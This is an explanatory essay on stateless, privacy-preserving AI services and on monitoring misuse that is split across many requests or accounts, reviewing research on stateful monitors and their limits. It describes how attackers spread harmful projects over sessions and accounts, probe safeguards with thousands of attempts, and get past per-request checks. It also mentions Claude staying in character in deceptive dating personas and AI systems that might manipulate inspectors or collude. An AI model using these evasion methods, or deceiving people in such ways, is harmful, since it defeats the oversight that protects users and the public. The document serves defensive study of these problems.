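# Private, stateless AI access and the detection of misuse spread over many requests

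## Why would a system be built so that its problem-solver knows nothing about its users?

When access to an AI system is private and stateless, the system carries nothing over from one task to the next, and the company that runs it keeps few or no records. Some arguments in AI safety favour this arrangement, as do ordinary concerns about privacy. Its drawback is that some kinds of misuse can be detected only by comparing many requests.

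The arrangement suits a design that splits the work between two components. A *translator*, usually a large language model, turns a person's request from ordinary language into a formal problem. A *solver* returns an answer to that problem, and the translator turns the answer back into ordinary language. In the strict version of the design, the solver knows nothing about the person who asked, or about people in general.

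### One request through both components

Delivery planning is a harmless example. A small firm with one van and one depot wants the shortest way to deliver to three customers. *Not All Problems Are Best Modeled as MILP* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes a case of this size, in which the van carries 16 units and customers B, C and D need 10, 5 and 8. The problem description gives the distance between every pair of places.

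Their system, OptiDSL, uses a language model as the translator. The model compares the description with short summaries of several standard file formats, picks the one for vehicle routing and fills in its fields. It has to infer some of them. For example, if the description mentions that vehicles need not return to the starting point, the model must infer that the OPEN_ROUTE setting should be on. For the three-customer case, the finished file contains the type of problem, the number of places, the van's capacity, a four-by-four table of distances, a list of demands and the number of the depot. Customer B is now node 2, and the file doesn't include street names, the goods or the reason for the trip.

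The solver receives a graph with a cost function. Each place is a node, each possible drive from node *i* to node *j* has a cost *c(i,j)*, here its distance, and a variable *x(i,j)* equals 1 if the van makes that drive and 0 otherwise. The solver looks for the values of *x* that minimize the sum of *c(i,j)·x(i,j)*, subject to rules. One rule is that the van must enter and leave each customer exactly once. Another, as given in the survey *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (Xiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), is that at least *q/Q* routes, rounded up, must leave any group of customers with total demand *q*, where *Q* is the van's capacity. Here the total demand is 23 and the capacity is 16, so the van has to go out at least twice. B and D together would overload it. Serving B and C on one round and D on another takes 19 units of distance, as does serving C and D together and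 B alone. Three separate rounds would take 22. The solver returns one of the two 19-unit plans, and the translator puts it into a sentence for the driver.

Engineers adopted this split for accuracy. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, built an early version for robots because language models could not reliably solve long planning problems, while conventional planning programs could once the problem was written in a formal planning language. The translation remains a weak point. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six models translate video game testers' informally written goals, and traced occasional failures to ambiguous wording and to limits in how the formal language represented the game. Xiu and colleagues list typical errors in routing, such as a reversed constraint or a variable with the wrong meaning.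 A solver that has no information about the firm cannot detect such an error, so it will solve the mistranslated problem.

### The case against models of people

The safety argument concerns learned systems that could take on hard problems in engineering or science. These would be much more capable than a conventional route optimiser, which gives nobody cause to fear manipulation. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) gives reasons to build such systems without "human models", meaning any learned representation of what people prefer or how they think. One example is a program that predicts whether people will approve of a described outcome.

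Kumar and Garrabrant's central worry is that modelling people is close to manipulating them. A system that wanted to hide its activity, get past a security measure or persuade an operator would need to predict which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook, and an accurate model of human psychology would let it do so. Developers may also build a system slightly wrong, through a bug or confusion about their own aims, and such a system is more dangerous if it has a good model of people than if it represents only graphs and costs. Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of a flipped sign in the objective, which would make a system solving an abstract puzzle play badly, but would make a system whose objective represents human preferences work towards what people least want.

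Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that inspecting a system's work gives better evidence of its quality when the system lacks detailed knowledge of its inspectors. Suppose an AI system designs a mass transit network for a new city, and engineers inspect the design before building it. They can judge only whether it looks good to them. If the system's knowledge is mostly about transit, a design that looks good probably is good. But a system with detailed knowledge of what engineers approve of may have found a bad design that looks good to them, so their approval is weaker evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who prepares from past exam papers, which raises the student's score but makes it a weaker measure of their grasp of the subject. They concede that avoiding models of humans doesn't remove the problem. Engineers who reject odd-looking designs and then adjust the system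 are still selecting for designs that get past them, though this pressure is weaker and acts less often.

Kumar and Garrabrant raise two difficulties that apply to the split design. The first is that even abstract tasks carry some trace of the people who set them. A table of distances between forty real addresses, for instance, might be distinctive enough for somebody with a road map to work out the city. The second is that they want useful tasks turned into formal problems either by humans or by systems that do not model humans, and a language model trained on human writing is neither. The split design therefore still models humans, but only in the translator, and the safety argument covers only the solver. That is a worthwhile gain if the solver is much more capable than the translator, but a doubtful one if the translator is just as powerful.

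### What human oversight loses

The main objection is that a solver without models of people is harder for people to supervise. Supervisors can judge a system by its results alone, or they can also judge its reasoning, approving some steps and rejecting others. Feedback on reasoning contains a lot of information about how people think and what they accept, and the system absorbs it during training. Developers who want to keep that information out must therefore train mostly on results. The solver then has to discover its own ways of reasoning, which may be ways that no person can follow.

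How much this matters depends on the task. A short program can add up the distances in a delivery plan and check the loads without anyone knowing how the solver found the plan. No such program exists for a transit network, where the formula leaves out much of what people care about. The objection is therefore weakest for the problems that the split design handles best, since a machine can usually score the answer to a problem that fits into a file with a cost function.

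Defenders of the design also reply that it makes the solver easier to inspect. If researchers have tools that show, at least roughly, what a system is reasoning about, they can treat any reasoning about people as a fault in a solver that should never think about them. In a system that models people legitimately, they would have to tell honest modelling from deceptive modelling, which is a much finer distinction. This argument assumes the tools are good enough to enforce the simple rule. It also gets weaker as solvers become more capable, because a very capable system with goals of its own would have a reason to find out about people, who control resources it could use. The design seems a good trade-off for a moderately capable solver whose answers can be checked. For more capable solvers, or ones whose answers can't be checked, nobody has put the two risks on a common scale.

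### Stateless episodes

Even if a solver's training data excludes people, it could still learn about them from the requests it receives. Suppose a bakery sends its delivery problem every morning. A single file shows only four nodes and some numbers, but two hundred files show the same depot each time, demand that climbs before weekends, a customer who appears only on Fridays, and a fortnight in August with no deliveries. A solver that kept all this could infer what kind of business was sending the files, and quite possibly which one. With thousands of senders, it could build up the general picture of human habits that its designers meant to exclude.

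In a *stateless episode*, the solver starts each task from a fixed point and carries nothing over to the next, so information can't build up across tasks. This reset doesn't remove what the solver learned in training or hide what a single request reveals.

Eric Drexler's essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* gives a further reason for the practice, which is that it makes it harder for several AI systems to collude to deceive their users. Collusion is easier among parties that deal with each other repeatedly and can observe what the others did. Fixed models that take on one problem after another make what Drexler calls "history-blind, single-move decisions", so they have less opportunity for such dealings. He adds that developers have an everyday motive to use fixed models, since they give stable results.

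Forgetting differs from another safety idea that also relies on episodes. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a theoretical agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The episode ends when the operator leaves. At step *j* of episode *i*, which has *m* steps, the agent maximises the expected value of

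*r(i,j) + r(i,j+1) + … + r(i,m−1)*,

the rewards that remain in the current episode. No reward from episode *i+1* enters the sum. The agent cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received every reward it was trying to get, so power over the outside world is of no use to it. Yet this agent remembers everything. It starts each episode with beliefs drawn from its entire history, and those beliefs include hypotheses about how a particular human mentor behaves. Cohen and colleagues take away the motive for influencing people and leave the knowledge. A stateless solver gives up the knowledge that would come from past requests; whether it has a motive depends on how its developers trained it. The agent is also a mathematical construction far too demanding to run, as they say themselves.

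Experiments suggest some caution about fixes that target a system's incentives. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) studies learners that can benefit from changing the environment in which they will later operate. It proposes rotating learners through different environments, so that none stays long enough to benefit from the changes it made. This worked in simple test environments but failed in a simulated content recommender.

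Statelessness is less convenient for the user, since the bakery has to supply its depot and its van's capacity every morning. *L3M+P* (2025) avoids this inconvenience by adding a knowledge base to the robot planner of Liu and colleagues. A household robot updates the knowledge base from conversations and sensors, so nobody has to describe the state of the house before each task. The system keeps this memory outside the planner, which still receives a complete formal problem every time and retains nothing about the household.

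### Minimal logging

A solver that stores nothing doesn't stop others from keeping copies of a request. The bakery's request reaches the translator in plain language, perhaps with street names and customers' names, and may then end up in an error log, a billing system or a training dataset. The case for minimal logging starts with these copies, and it holds however simple the solver is.

Records of past requests put users at risk from people who have access to them. The service itself may use old requests for purposes the user never had in mind, and others may obtain them by theft, by court order or by buying the company. A bakery's customer list would interest a competitor, and a medical courier's requests could show who receives which drugs. A company can promise to handle such records carefully, but the promise doesn't bind a thief, and a new owner may drop it. The company can avoid these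 risks by never making the records.

The privacy and safety cases can support different designs in practice. A researcher who worries only about manipulation by the solver has no objection to a locked archive of requests that the solver can never read, and may want one for investigating accidents. A user who worries only about the archive may not mind a solver that improves with use, as long as nobody can recover a request from the solver.

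### Memory, storage and linking

People often call a service "private" or "stateless" when they mean only one of three things: the solver does not remember earlier tasks, nobody stores the requests, or nobody can *link* two requests, that is, establish that they come from, or serve, the same person or group. Each of these can hold without the others.

| Arrangement | Does the solver remember? | Does anyone store the request? | Can anyone link two requests? |
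|---|---|---|---|
| The solver adjusts its search method after every task; the service has no accounts and deletes every request | Yes | No | No |
| The solver resets after every task; the service archives requests in random order, without names, accounts or times | No | Yes | No |
| The solver resets after every task; the service deletes every request and keeps a count of requests for each account | No | No | Yes |

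The separation is less clean in practice than in the table. If the adjusted search method kept details of particular problems, the solver's memory would in effect store requests. Requests in the shuffled archive are hard to link only as long as their contents don't reveal the sender. Anyone who noticed the same depot distances in two hundred files could regroup the bakery's requests without any account numbers.

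A user is safest from the solver, and from anyone who obtains the service's records, when the answer to all three questions is no. But such a service also makes it as hard as possible to compare requests, and comparing them is the only way to detect *divided misuse*, in which someone pursues a harmful project through several requests that would each be acceptable alone.

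## What does a checker miss when it forgets each request, and how much does memory recover?

A safety check on an AI service usually examines one request or conversation and either allows or refuses it. If the check keeps no record afterwards, it can only detect harm that is visible in that request or conversation, and misuse spread over many of them leaves little to detect in each. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes a case from an OpenAI threat report in which people used a language model at each step of the recruitment process to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters in some requests and answers to interview questions in others, just as honest job seekers do every day.

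*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calls a user's message directly harmful if its content alone realises a harmful aim, and calls messages contextually harmful if some set of them jointly realises one. Ideally, a monitor steps in by the time the last message of such a set arrives. But nobody can list every harmful aim in advance, which limits any monitor that works from a list.

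### The arithmetic of forgetting

Suppose a harmful project needs four answers, A, B, C and D, and that ordinary users ask for each of them too. A checker without memory sees only the current request, so the probability that it flags a request can't depend on what the sender asked before. Suppose also that each wording of the request for A is equally common among harmful projects and ordinary users. The checker then flags both groups' requests for A at the same rate on average, and the same goes for B, C and D. A more intelligent checker may give each wording a different probability of being flagged, but its average rates for the two groups are still equal.

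If the checker flags 1% of the requests for each answer, and the flags are independent, the project gets all four answers with probability 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, so the checker interrupts it 3.9% of the time. To interrupt half of such projects, the checker must flag 15.9% of the requests for each answer, since (1 − 0.159)⁴ ≈ 0.5. About 16% of ordinary requests for these answers would then meet a *false block*, the refusal of a request that served no harmful project. Interrupting nine projects in ten takes a flag rate of 44%. Independence matters little here, because even if the flags depend on each other, four requests at a 1% flag rate give at most a 4% chance of an interruption, and reaching 50% takes a flag rate of at least 12.5%.

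Longer projects get flagged more often, but so do ordinary users who send many requests. If each request has a 1% chance of being flagged, a project that needs forty answers has a 33% chance of at least one flag, and so does an engineer who sends forty ordinary requests of the same kinds.

Real requests rarely match this well. Let *d* be the total variation distance between the two groups of requests, which is the smallest share of one group you would have to replace to make it match the other. The two flag rates can differ by at most *d*. If *d* is 5%, a checker that flags 1% of ordinary requests could flag up to 6% of the project's requests. At 6%, it would interrupt a four-answer project 22% of the time instead of 3.9%, so even a slight sign of the project's purpose in each request can help the checker a lot.

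Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how faint the trace is. They had a model rewrite a public set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, which current models answer freely, into more dangerous questions, and kept those that safety-trained models refused. They then split both the original and the refused questions into sub-questions and tested whether a detector could tell which kind each sub-question came from. They scored the detector by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, scored 0.60 on the sub-questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of refusing. After extra training on a fifth of the test material, it scored 0.76 on the sub-questions and 0.89 on jailbreaks. The trace is therefore detectable but weak, even when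 the defender has trained on examples of the same attack.

Models' own refusals also weaken when context is missing. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models two harmful tasks in three ways, with all the steps in one prompt, with the steps in sequence in one conversation, and with each step in a separate session. They counted a run as a success if the results covered at least half of a checklist for the task. Over 1,080 runs, the average success rate rose from 18.7% with one prompt to 26% with one conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions. Two of the models showed no meaningful rise.

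In the split design, a check at the solver would have even less information, because the bakery's delivery file would look the same for any cargo.

### Projects, probing and volume

Comparing requests can reveal projects divided among them, repeated probing of the safeguards, and harm that comes from volume. A monitor needs to remember different things to catch each kind of misuse.

The best-known divided project is an espionage campaign of 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected suspicious activity in mid-September and determined its nature only after further investigation. MITRE, an American non-profit that publicly catalogues attackers' methods, attributes the campaign to a group with likely links to China and puts the number of targets at about 30, including technology firms, banks, chemical companies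 and government bodies. The operators gave Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, a series of discrete tasks. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes these as small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and adds that Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic banned the accounts involved. The case shows that comparing sessions can expose a divided project, but not how many others went unnoticed.

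When someone probes a checker for weaknesses, the individual requests often look suspicious, and the checker may well refuse nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes another AI developer that wanted to extract Claude's step-by-step reasoning, which Anthropic tries to withhold because competitors can train their own models on it. The developer sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. The vast majority failed, but the developer used the techniques that worked in a larger operation. Even a checker that stops 99.9% of attempts lets through twelve out of 12,000. So many failures would have been a strong warning, since few ordinary users ask thousands of times for something the service keeps refusing, but a checker that keeps no record of its refusals can't count them.

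Requests that are individually unremarkable can add up to harm. The same report describes an app studio that used Claude to run dating profiles and advertised the service as fully human. Anthropic found that over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked with at least 25,000 people, in roughly 2.36 million messages. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the deception nor the charges for messages were visible in any single exchange. Claude's reasoning identified the harm in a few of the sampled conversations, but its replies stayed in character.

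The largest volumes in the report come from *distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. At the peak they sent nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or fewer than 860 per account. A busy software firm might send that many from one account, so the activity stands out much more clearly once someone groups the accounts. Every request carried the same added instruction, which made the accounts easier to group.

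A service can catch probing and high volume while storing little information. If it deleted every request and kept only a count of requests and refusals for each account, it could still detect 12,000 failures from one sender. It could not detect that somebody had collected A, B, C and D, because that requires knowing what the requests were about. Detecting divided projects therefore conflicts most with privacy.

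Memory gives a reviewer more to judge by, but even the full content of a user's exchanges may not show what the user wants the answers for. The biology section of Anthropic's 2026 report describes exchanges that look beneficial individually and show warning signs only in combination. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals, work that could help to spot a natural pandemic strain early or help to create one. Anthropic banned the users in the five biology cases, partly because they had got around its regional restrictions, but it does not assert that they intended harm. It also concludes that a classifier without a reliable way to identify a user's intent cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm.

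### How a monitor remembers

A *stateful monitor* is a safety check that uses earlier requests as well as the current one. The simplest version keeps a record of only the current conversation, so it can catch misuse spread over several requests in that conversation but can't connect requests across conversations. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* proposes an external monitor of this kind, along with a dataset of 4,634 tasks for studying it.

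A user's history across conversations soon becomes too long for a language model to reread at every request. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues instead keep a running summary for each user. A classifier scores every prompt for harmfulness, and the summary holds the 30 highest-scoring prompts, however old they are. A monitor that kept only the latest few dozen requests would lose older ones as the user sent more. When a new request arrives, a language model acting as a judge reads the prompts in the summary from most to least suspicious and labels the user harmful or benign. If the label is harmful, the service denies further requests.

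The difficulty is choosing what to remember. Isak and Dressman point out that a login page or a few lines of code for sending email become incriminating only when combined with certain other pieces, which the user may obtain much later. A summary that ranks requests by how bad they look at the time can leave out pieces that will matter later. Their system, Magnet, therefore keeps a list of the capabilities the service has already supplied to a user and doesn't try to guess intent.

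Magnet starts from a library in which experts have broken down each kind of attack into the components it requires. After session *j*, a language model reads the assistant's answers and fills in a row of ones and zeros, *v(j)*, with a 1 for every component that the answers supplied. It reads only the answers, because users can easily change the purpose they state in a request. The user's inventory is

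*V = v(1) OR v(2) OR … OR v(n)*,

so a component counts as present once any session has supplied it. In the example with four answers, a first session that supplies A gives (1,0,0,0). A second session about holiday plans gives (0,0,0,0), and a third that supplies A again along with C gives (1,0,1,0). The inventory is then (1,0,1,0), two components out of four. Magnet flags the user when the inventory contains a set fraction of what some attack requires. Reviewers can check such a verdict, since it names the components. But the method covers only attacks that an expert has already broken down.

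An inventory that never shrinks also makes long-term customers look more suspicious over time. Suppose that each session of an ordinary professional has an independent 1% chance of supplying each of the four components. The chance that one session supplies all four is one in 100 million. After 200 sessions, the professional has an 87% chance of having supplied any given component and a 56% chance of having supplied all four. The provider could let entries expire after some months, but it would then miss slow projects. The right period depends on how often ordinary work calls for the same combination, and the provider can't learn that from any published taxonomy of attacks.

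Brown, Bhargav and colleagues take a different approach and group requests by content, whichever account they came from. For each new request, their monitor goes through these steps:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the request with its conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model converts the same text into a vector *e*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar content lie close together.
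3. The monitor compares *e* with the centre *c(j)* of every existing cluster and picks the cluster with the largest inner product ⟨*e*, *c(j)*⟩. If even this value falls below a threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise the monitor adds the request to the cluster and updates the centre.
4. The cluster keeps a store of suspicious requests with their scores, discards duplicates and sorts the rest by score.
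5. In a small minority of cases, a second judge reads the current request beside the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster, and allows or refuses it.

A request goes to the second judge if its own score is high but not high enough for immediate refusal, or if its cluster has gathered enough evidence. A cluster has enough evidence when its *k* highest scores add up to more than a threshold and each of them passes a minimum. Suppose, with invented settings, that *k* is 5, the threshold is 2 and the minimum is 0.3. If five accounts each send one request to the same cluster and each request scores 0.45, the scores add up to 2.25 and the requests go to the second judge, although none of them would have gone there alone.

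Comparing each request with the *M* cluster centres takes far less time than comparing it with all *N* earlier transcripts, because one centre stands for many transcripts. The full comparison would take time proportional to *N*, and regrouping everything from scratch would take time proportional to *N*². In the tests, the added delay was negligible for about 99% of the traffic, and the second judge slowed down only the rest. That judge was the same small model as the first monitor, GPT-4.1 mini, so its only advantage was that it had more to read. A provider could use a more capable model at this stage, since so few requests reach it.

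### What memory recovered in tests

In experiments by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, the gain from the summary depended on which model acted as judge. They simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier queries, and a harmful user's history mixed harmless questions with sub-questions of dangerous ones. The summary raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 when the judge was the specially trained Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 when it was Llama 3 70B, a larger general model. The larger model was worse at judging single prompts but better at detecting a pattern across thirty. Both models are weak by the standards of 2026, so a current model might gain more.

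The summary helped most when harmful prompts were rare. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues set each detector to catch 90% of the harmful cases and measured its precision, the share of its flags that were correct. With one harmful prompt in 1,000, the single-prompt check had a precision of 0.3% and the summary 13.9%, though the comparison is inexact because the first judges prompts and the second judges users. As harmful prompts went from one in ten to one in 4,000, the single-prompt check's precision fell sharply, but the summary's stayed between 13% and 19%. At 13.9% precision, the summary method still flags about six harmless users for every harmful one.

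Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 simulated histories. A detector that judged each session alone caught 44.6% of the attacks. One that kept a summary of the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%, and Magnet's inventory caught 75.0%. About 95% of each detector's flags were correct. Most of the gain came from keeping any record of earlier sessions. The set is described as balanced, and if that means half the histories were attacks, the inventory caught about five more than the summary. The gap was wider in a second test. When the history contained 25 copies of one session, the summary's catch rate fell from 59% to 43%, because the duplicates filled its limited space, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%.

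These results come from only two kinds of harm. Isak and Dressman assumed that each attacker used a single account, and Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues likewise assumed that each user had a stable identity. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) notes that a stateful monitor's effectiveness is limited by the span of interactions it has access to.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested their clusters on attacks that did cross accounts. They had an automated system spread 50 hacking exercises over separate accounts, then hid the resulting conversations among 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones, mostly from programming agents. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

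| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Without memory | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With memory | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Without memory | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With memory | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Without memory | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With memory | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With memory, the monitor caught roughly a tenth more of all campaigns at the same refusal rate. At a catch rate of 85%, memory halved the number of harmless conversations the monitor disrupted. It also helped the monitor catch campaigns sooner, which matters because the later steps of an intrusion tend to do the most damage. On a measure of the slowest detections, the number of harmful steps before a refusal fell from 37.2 to 25.4, at settings where the monitor with memory also caught more campaigns.

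The monitor without memory did much better here than you would expect from the arithmetic for identical requests. A check that refused 2.72% of conversations at random would need a campaign of about 50 conversations to catch it 75% of the time. Unless the campaigns were that long, the individual conversations must have contained some sign of their purpose. Memory adds up these signs, so if each request looked like ordinary work, every score in the cluster would be low and the sum would never reach the threshold. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor doesn't solve the problem and that a determined attacker can still hide evidence. An inventory of capabilities depends less on suspicious-looking requests, but it needs a reliable way to connect the sessions and an expert who has foreseen the attack.

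The clusters also helped against probing. Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor attacked successive versions of it for two months, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, even for ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers kept reusing variants of earlier attempts. The tests also exposed two faults. Related requests were sometimes assigned to neighbouring clusters, which delayed a review, so the final version reviews nearby clusters together. Ambiguous requests also stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused many false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and shows the judge only the highest-ranking evidence.

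### Ten projects among ten million accounts

A monitor that looks accurate in a test can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags, because tests contain a far larger share of attacks than real traffic probably does. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, and ten of them are pursuing harmful projects. Its monitor detects 90% of real projects and raises a false alarm on 0.01% of innocent accounts. It will catch nine projects. It will also flag 0.01% of the 9,999,990 innocent accounts, which is 1,000 people. In general, if a share *π* of accounts is harmful, the monitor detects a share *r* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the probability that a flagged account is harmful is

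*πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)*.

With *π* at one in a million, *r* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.0001, the probability is 0.9%. With a perfect detection rate, the provider would catch ten projects instead of nine. For false alarms to be as few as true ones, it would have to lower the false-alarm rate to about one innocent account in 1.1 million.

No published test comes close to even the 0.01% false-alarm rate in this example. The lowest rate in the table above, 1.47% of harmless conversations, is almost 150 times higher. At one conversation per account, that would mean refusing 147,000 innocent people. Magnet's results imply a false-alarm rate of roughly 3.6%, again assuming half of its test histories were attacks. On 10 million accounts, Magnet would flag about 360,000 innocent people to catch seven or eight projects.

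These projections are probably too pessimistic. The harmless material in the tests resembled the attacks more than everyday traffic does. It consisted of programming work in one test and questions on hazardous subjects in another, and it included some failed attack attempts in the third. Most users of a general service ask about things like recipes and emails, which a monitor would less often mistake for misuse. The false alarms would fall mainly on people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as security engineers and virologists, and the rate for them could be far above the average.

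A check without memory would raise far more than a thousand false alarms. If each of the 10 million accounts sent a single request for A, B, C or D, the memoryless check that interrupts half of all four-answer projects would block about 1.6 million innocent requests to interrupt five projects. A provider that could use memory to reach the 0.01% false-alarm rate would disturb far fewer people and stop more projects.

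The effect of an alarm also depends on what the provider does next. If every alarm closes an account, about a thousand innocent people lose a service they may depend on. If each alarm only starts a review, the provider has 1,009 cases to check, which would take one person about ten weeks at 20 a day. Suppose that the reviewers clear 99% of the innocent accounts and confirm 90% of the harmful ones. About ten innocent accounts and eight harmful ones would remain flagged, so a flag that survives review is nearly as likely to be right as wrong. This works only if the reviewers make different mistakes from the monitor. A reviewer who sees the same thirty prompts and applies similar criteria will repeat many of the monitor's errors, so a useful review needs more of the user's history than the monitor had. The provider can supply that history only if it has kept it, and about a thousand of the 1,009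 people whose histories it opens will be innocent.

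## What happens when the requests cannot be traced to the same person?

Each of the thousand or so histories that those reviewers open belongs to an account, which may not correspond to one person. One person can hold several accounts, a whole department can share one, and two people with separate accounts can swap answers by email. A reviewer who reads one account's full history will still miss any part of a project that came through another. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ask how well a service can stop misuse split across many requests if it keeps every request but cannot tell who ends up with the answers.

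### Accounts and pooling groups

A service can sort its requests only by what it observes, such as the account, the time and the network route. To stop misuse spread over many requests, it would need to sort them by *pooling group*, meaning the person or people who combine a set of answers, whatever accounts they used to get them. Whether a harmful project succeeds depends on what such a group can put together, but the service cannot observe these groups directly, and accounts do not reliably identify them. A chemist with one account at work and another at home is a single pooling group, while a university's shared account may serve hundreds of pooling groups.

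Sun and colleagues give the defender in their model every other advantage. The defender remembers all earlier requests, has unlimited computing power and knows exactly which requests share an account or another visible trace. It can also look up which part of which harmful project a request would supply, which real monitors can only estimate. If this defender can't reach a given level of protection, no real monitor working from the same information can.

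### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose a harmful project needs three answers, A, B and C. In the service's log for one day, account 1 asks for A at nine o'clock, account 2 asks for B at eleven, and account 3 asks for C at two. The accounts have nothing visible in common.

This log has two possible explanations. The three accounts may belong to engineers at unrelated firms, each of whom needs one answer for ordinary work, or they may all belong to one group, which combines the answers that evening. The wording, times and accounts would be the same in either case, because the cases differ only in what happens after the service returns the answers.

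A monitor decides from the log, perhaps with some randomness, so it must treat the two worlds alike. If it answers all three requests, each engineer in the first world has at most one part, but the group in the second has a complete project. If it refuses C, it stops the project in the second world but wrongly blocks an innocent engineer in the first. Statisticians say that data fail to *identify* a quantity when two different values fit the data equally well. Here the log doesn't identify whether anyone is pooling answers or, if the monitor sometimes lets all three requests through, how often projects succeed.

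More analysis of the same log can't close this gap. The service could convert the requests into vectors, have a second model assess them, study the draft answers or look at the model's internal activations. Sun and colleagues prove that the results would be the same in both worlds, because the service computes them from the same requests. Evidence about pooling has to come from outside the log, such as a reliable check that two accounts have one owner or a record of how somebody used the answers.

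Real logs can be less ambiguous than this construction. People reuse phrases, keep regular hours and mention earlier work, and a monitor can use these habits to link their requests. But a monitor that does well at detecting projects spread over several accounts must be relying on such traces, so it will do worse when they are missing.

### What it costs to stop a project

A provider that can't tell the two worlds apart can still stop projects if it is willing to refuse some innocent people. Sun and colleagues calculate exactly how often it must refuse them when each request gets one attempt. They assume that the project's request for a part looks just like the ordinary requests for it, so each is equally likely to be the one whose answer goes into the project.

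Take one project, and let *c(i)* be the number of ordinary requests for part *i*. The argument has four steps:

1. If the monitor refuses the project's request for part *i* with probability *p(i)*, it refuses each ordinary request for that part with the same probability on average. This causes *c(i)·p(i)* expected false blocks.
2. The project fails if the monitor refuses at least one of its parts. The probability of this, *r*, can't exceed the sum of all the *p(i)*.
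3. Let *d* be the smallest of the *c(i)*, which belongs to the part that the fewest ordinary users want. Every unit of refusal probability costs at least *d* false blocks, so the total cost is at least *d·r*.
4. With several projects, the provider pays this price for each. If *D* is the sum of their *d* values, stopping every project with probability *r* costs at least *D·r* expected false blocks.

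A provider that accepts *B* expected false blocks can therefore stop projects with probability *B/D* at most, and the lowest achievable success rate for the project with the best chances is

*success = max(0, 1 − B/D)*.

Suppose that 10 ordinary users ask for A, 20 for B and 40 for C. Refusing every request for A always stops the project and causes 10 false blocks, fewer than refusing B or C would, so *D* is 10. If the provider will accept only five false blocks on average, it can toss a coin once to decide whether to refuse all the requests for A or none of them, and the project then succeeds half the time. Spreading the refusals over all three parts causes more false blocks for about the same protection. If the monitor refused each request independently with a probability of 20%, it would cause 14 false blocks on average and stop the project only 49% of the time.

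This example has 70 ordinary requests, so a 1% limit on false blocks allows 0.7 on average, and the project succeeds 93% of the time. A larger customer base doesn't change the success rate. If twice as many people asked for each part, the limit would allow twice as many false blocks, but the provider would need that many to stop the project equally often.

If there is more than one project, the provider does best to use the same coin for all of them. Suppose that a second project's least popular part has 15 ordinary requesters, which brings *D* to 25, and that the provider accepts 12.5 false blocks. The chance that at least one project succeeds is then 50% with a shared coin and 75% with a separate coin for each. No company would run a service that refuses a whole list of ordinary requests on some days and none on others, so the formula is better read as a limit on what any monitor can achieve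 than as advice.

The burden also falls unevenly. The ideal defender refuses whichever part has the fewest ordinary users, so it turns away the people with the most unusual legitimate needs.

### Regulars and newcomers

The provider can make far fewer false blocks if it can recognise its regular customers. Suppose that all 10 ordinary requests for A come from one laboratory that always uses the same account, while the project's request comes from an account the service has never seen. If the provider refuses the first request for A from any unfamiliar account, it blocks the project's only request for A and just one of the laboratory's requests, instead of all 10.

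Sun and colleagues calculated both extremes using the same set of 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 ordinary requests for parts of those tasks. When the ordinary requests for each part came from one recognisable regular user, stopping every harmful task meant refusing about 0.8% of the ordinary requests (91 of 11,393, or one per task). When every ordinary request came from an account that looked new, it meant refusing 17.5%.

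Real customers fall somewhere between these extremes. Sun and colleagues randomly assigned the ordinary requests to accounts in 800 different ways, varying the number of accounts. With 1% false blocks allowed, the typical project succeeded 80% of the time under the rule against unfamiliar accounts. It succeeded at most 36% of the time in the 5% of assignments where the rule worked best, and at least 91% of the time in the 5% where it worked worst. Protection thus depends heavily on how ordinary requests are spread across accounts, which the provider doesn't control.

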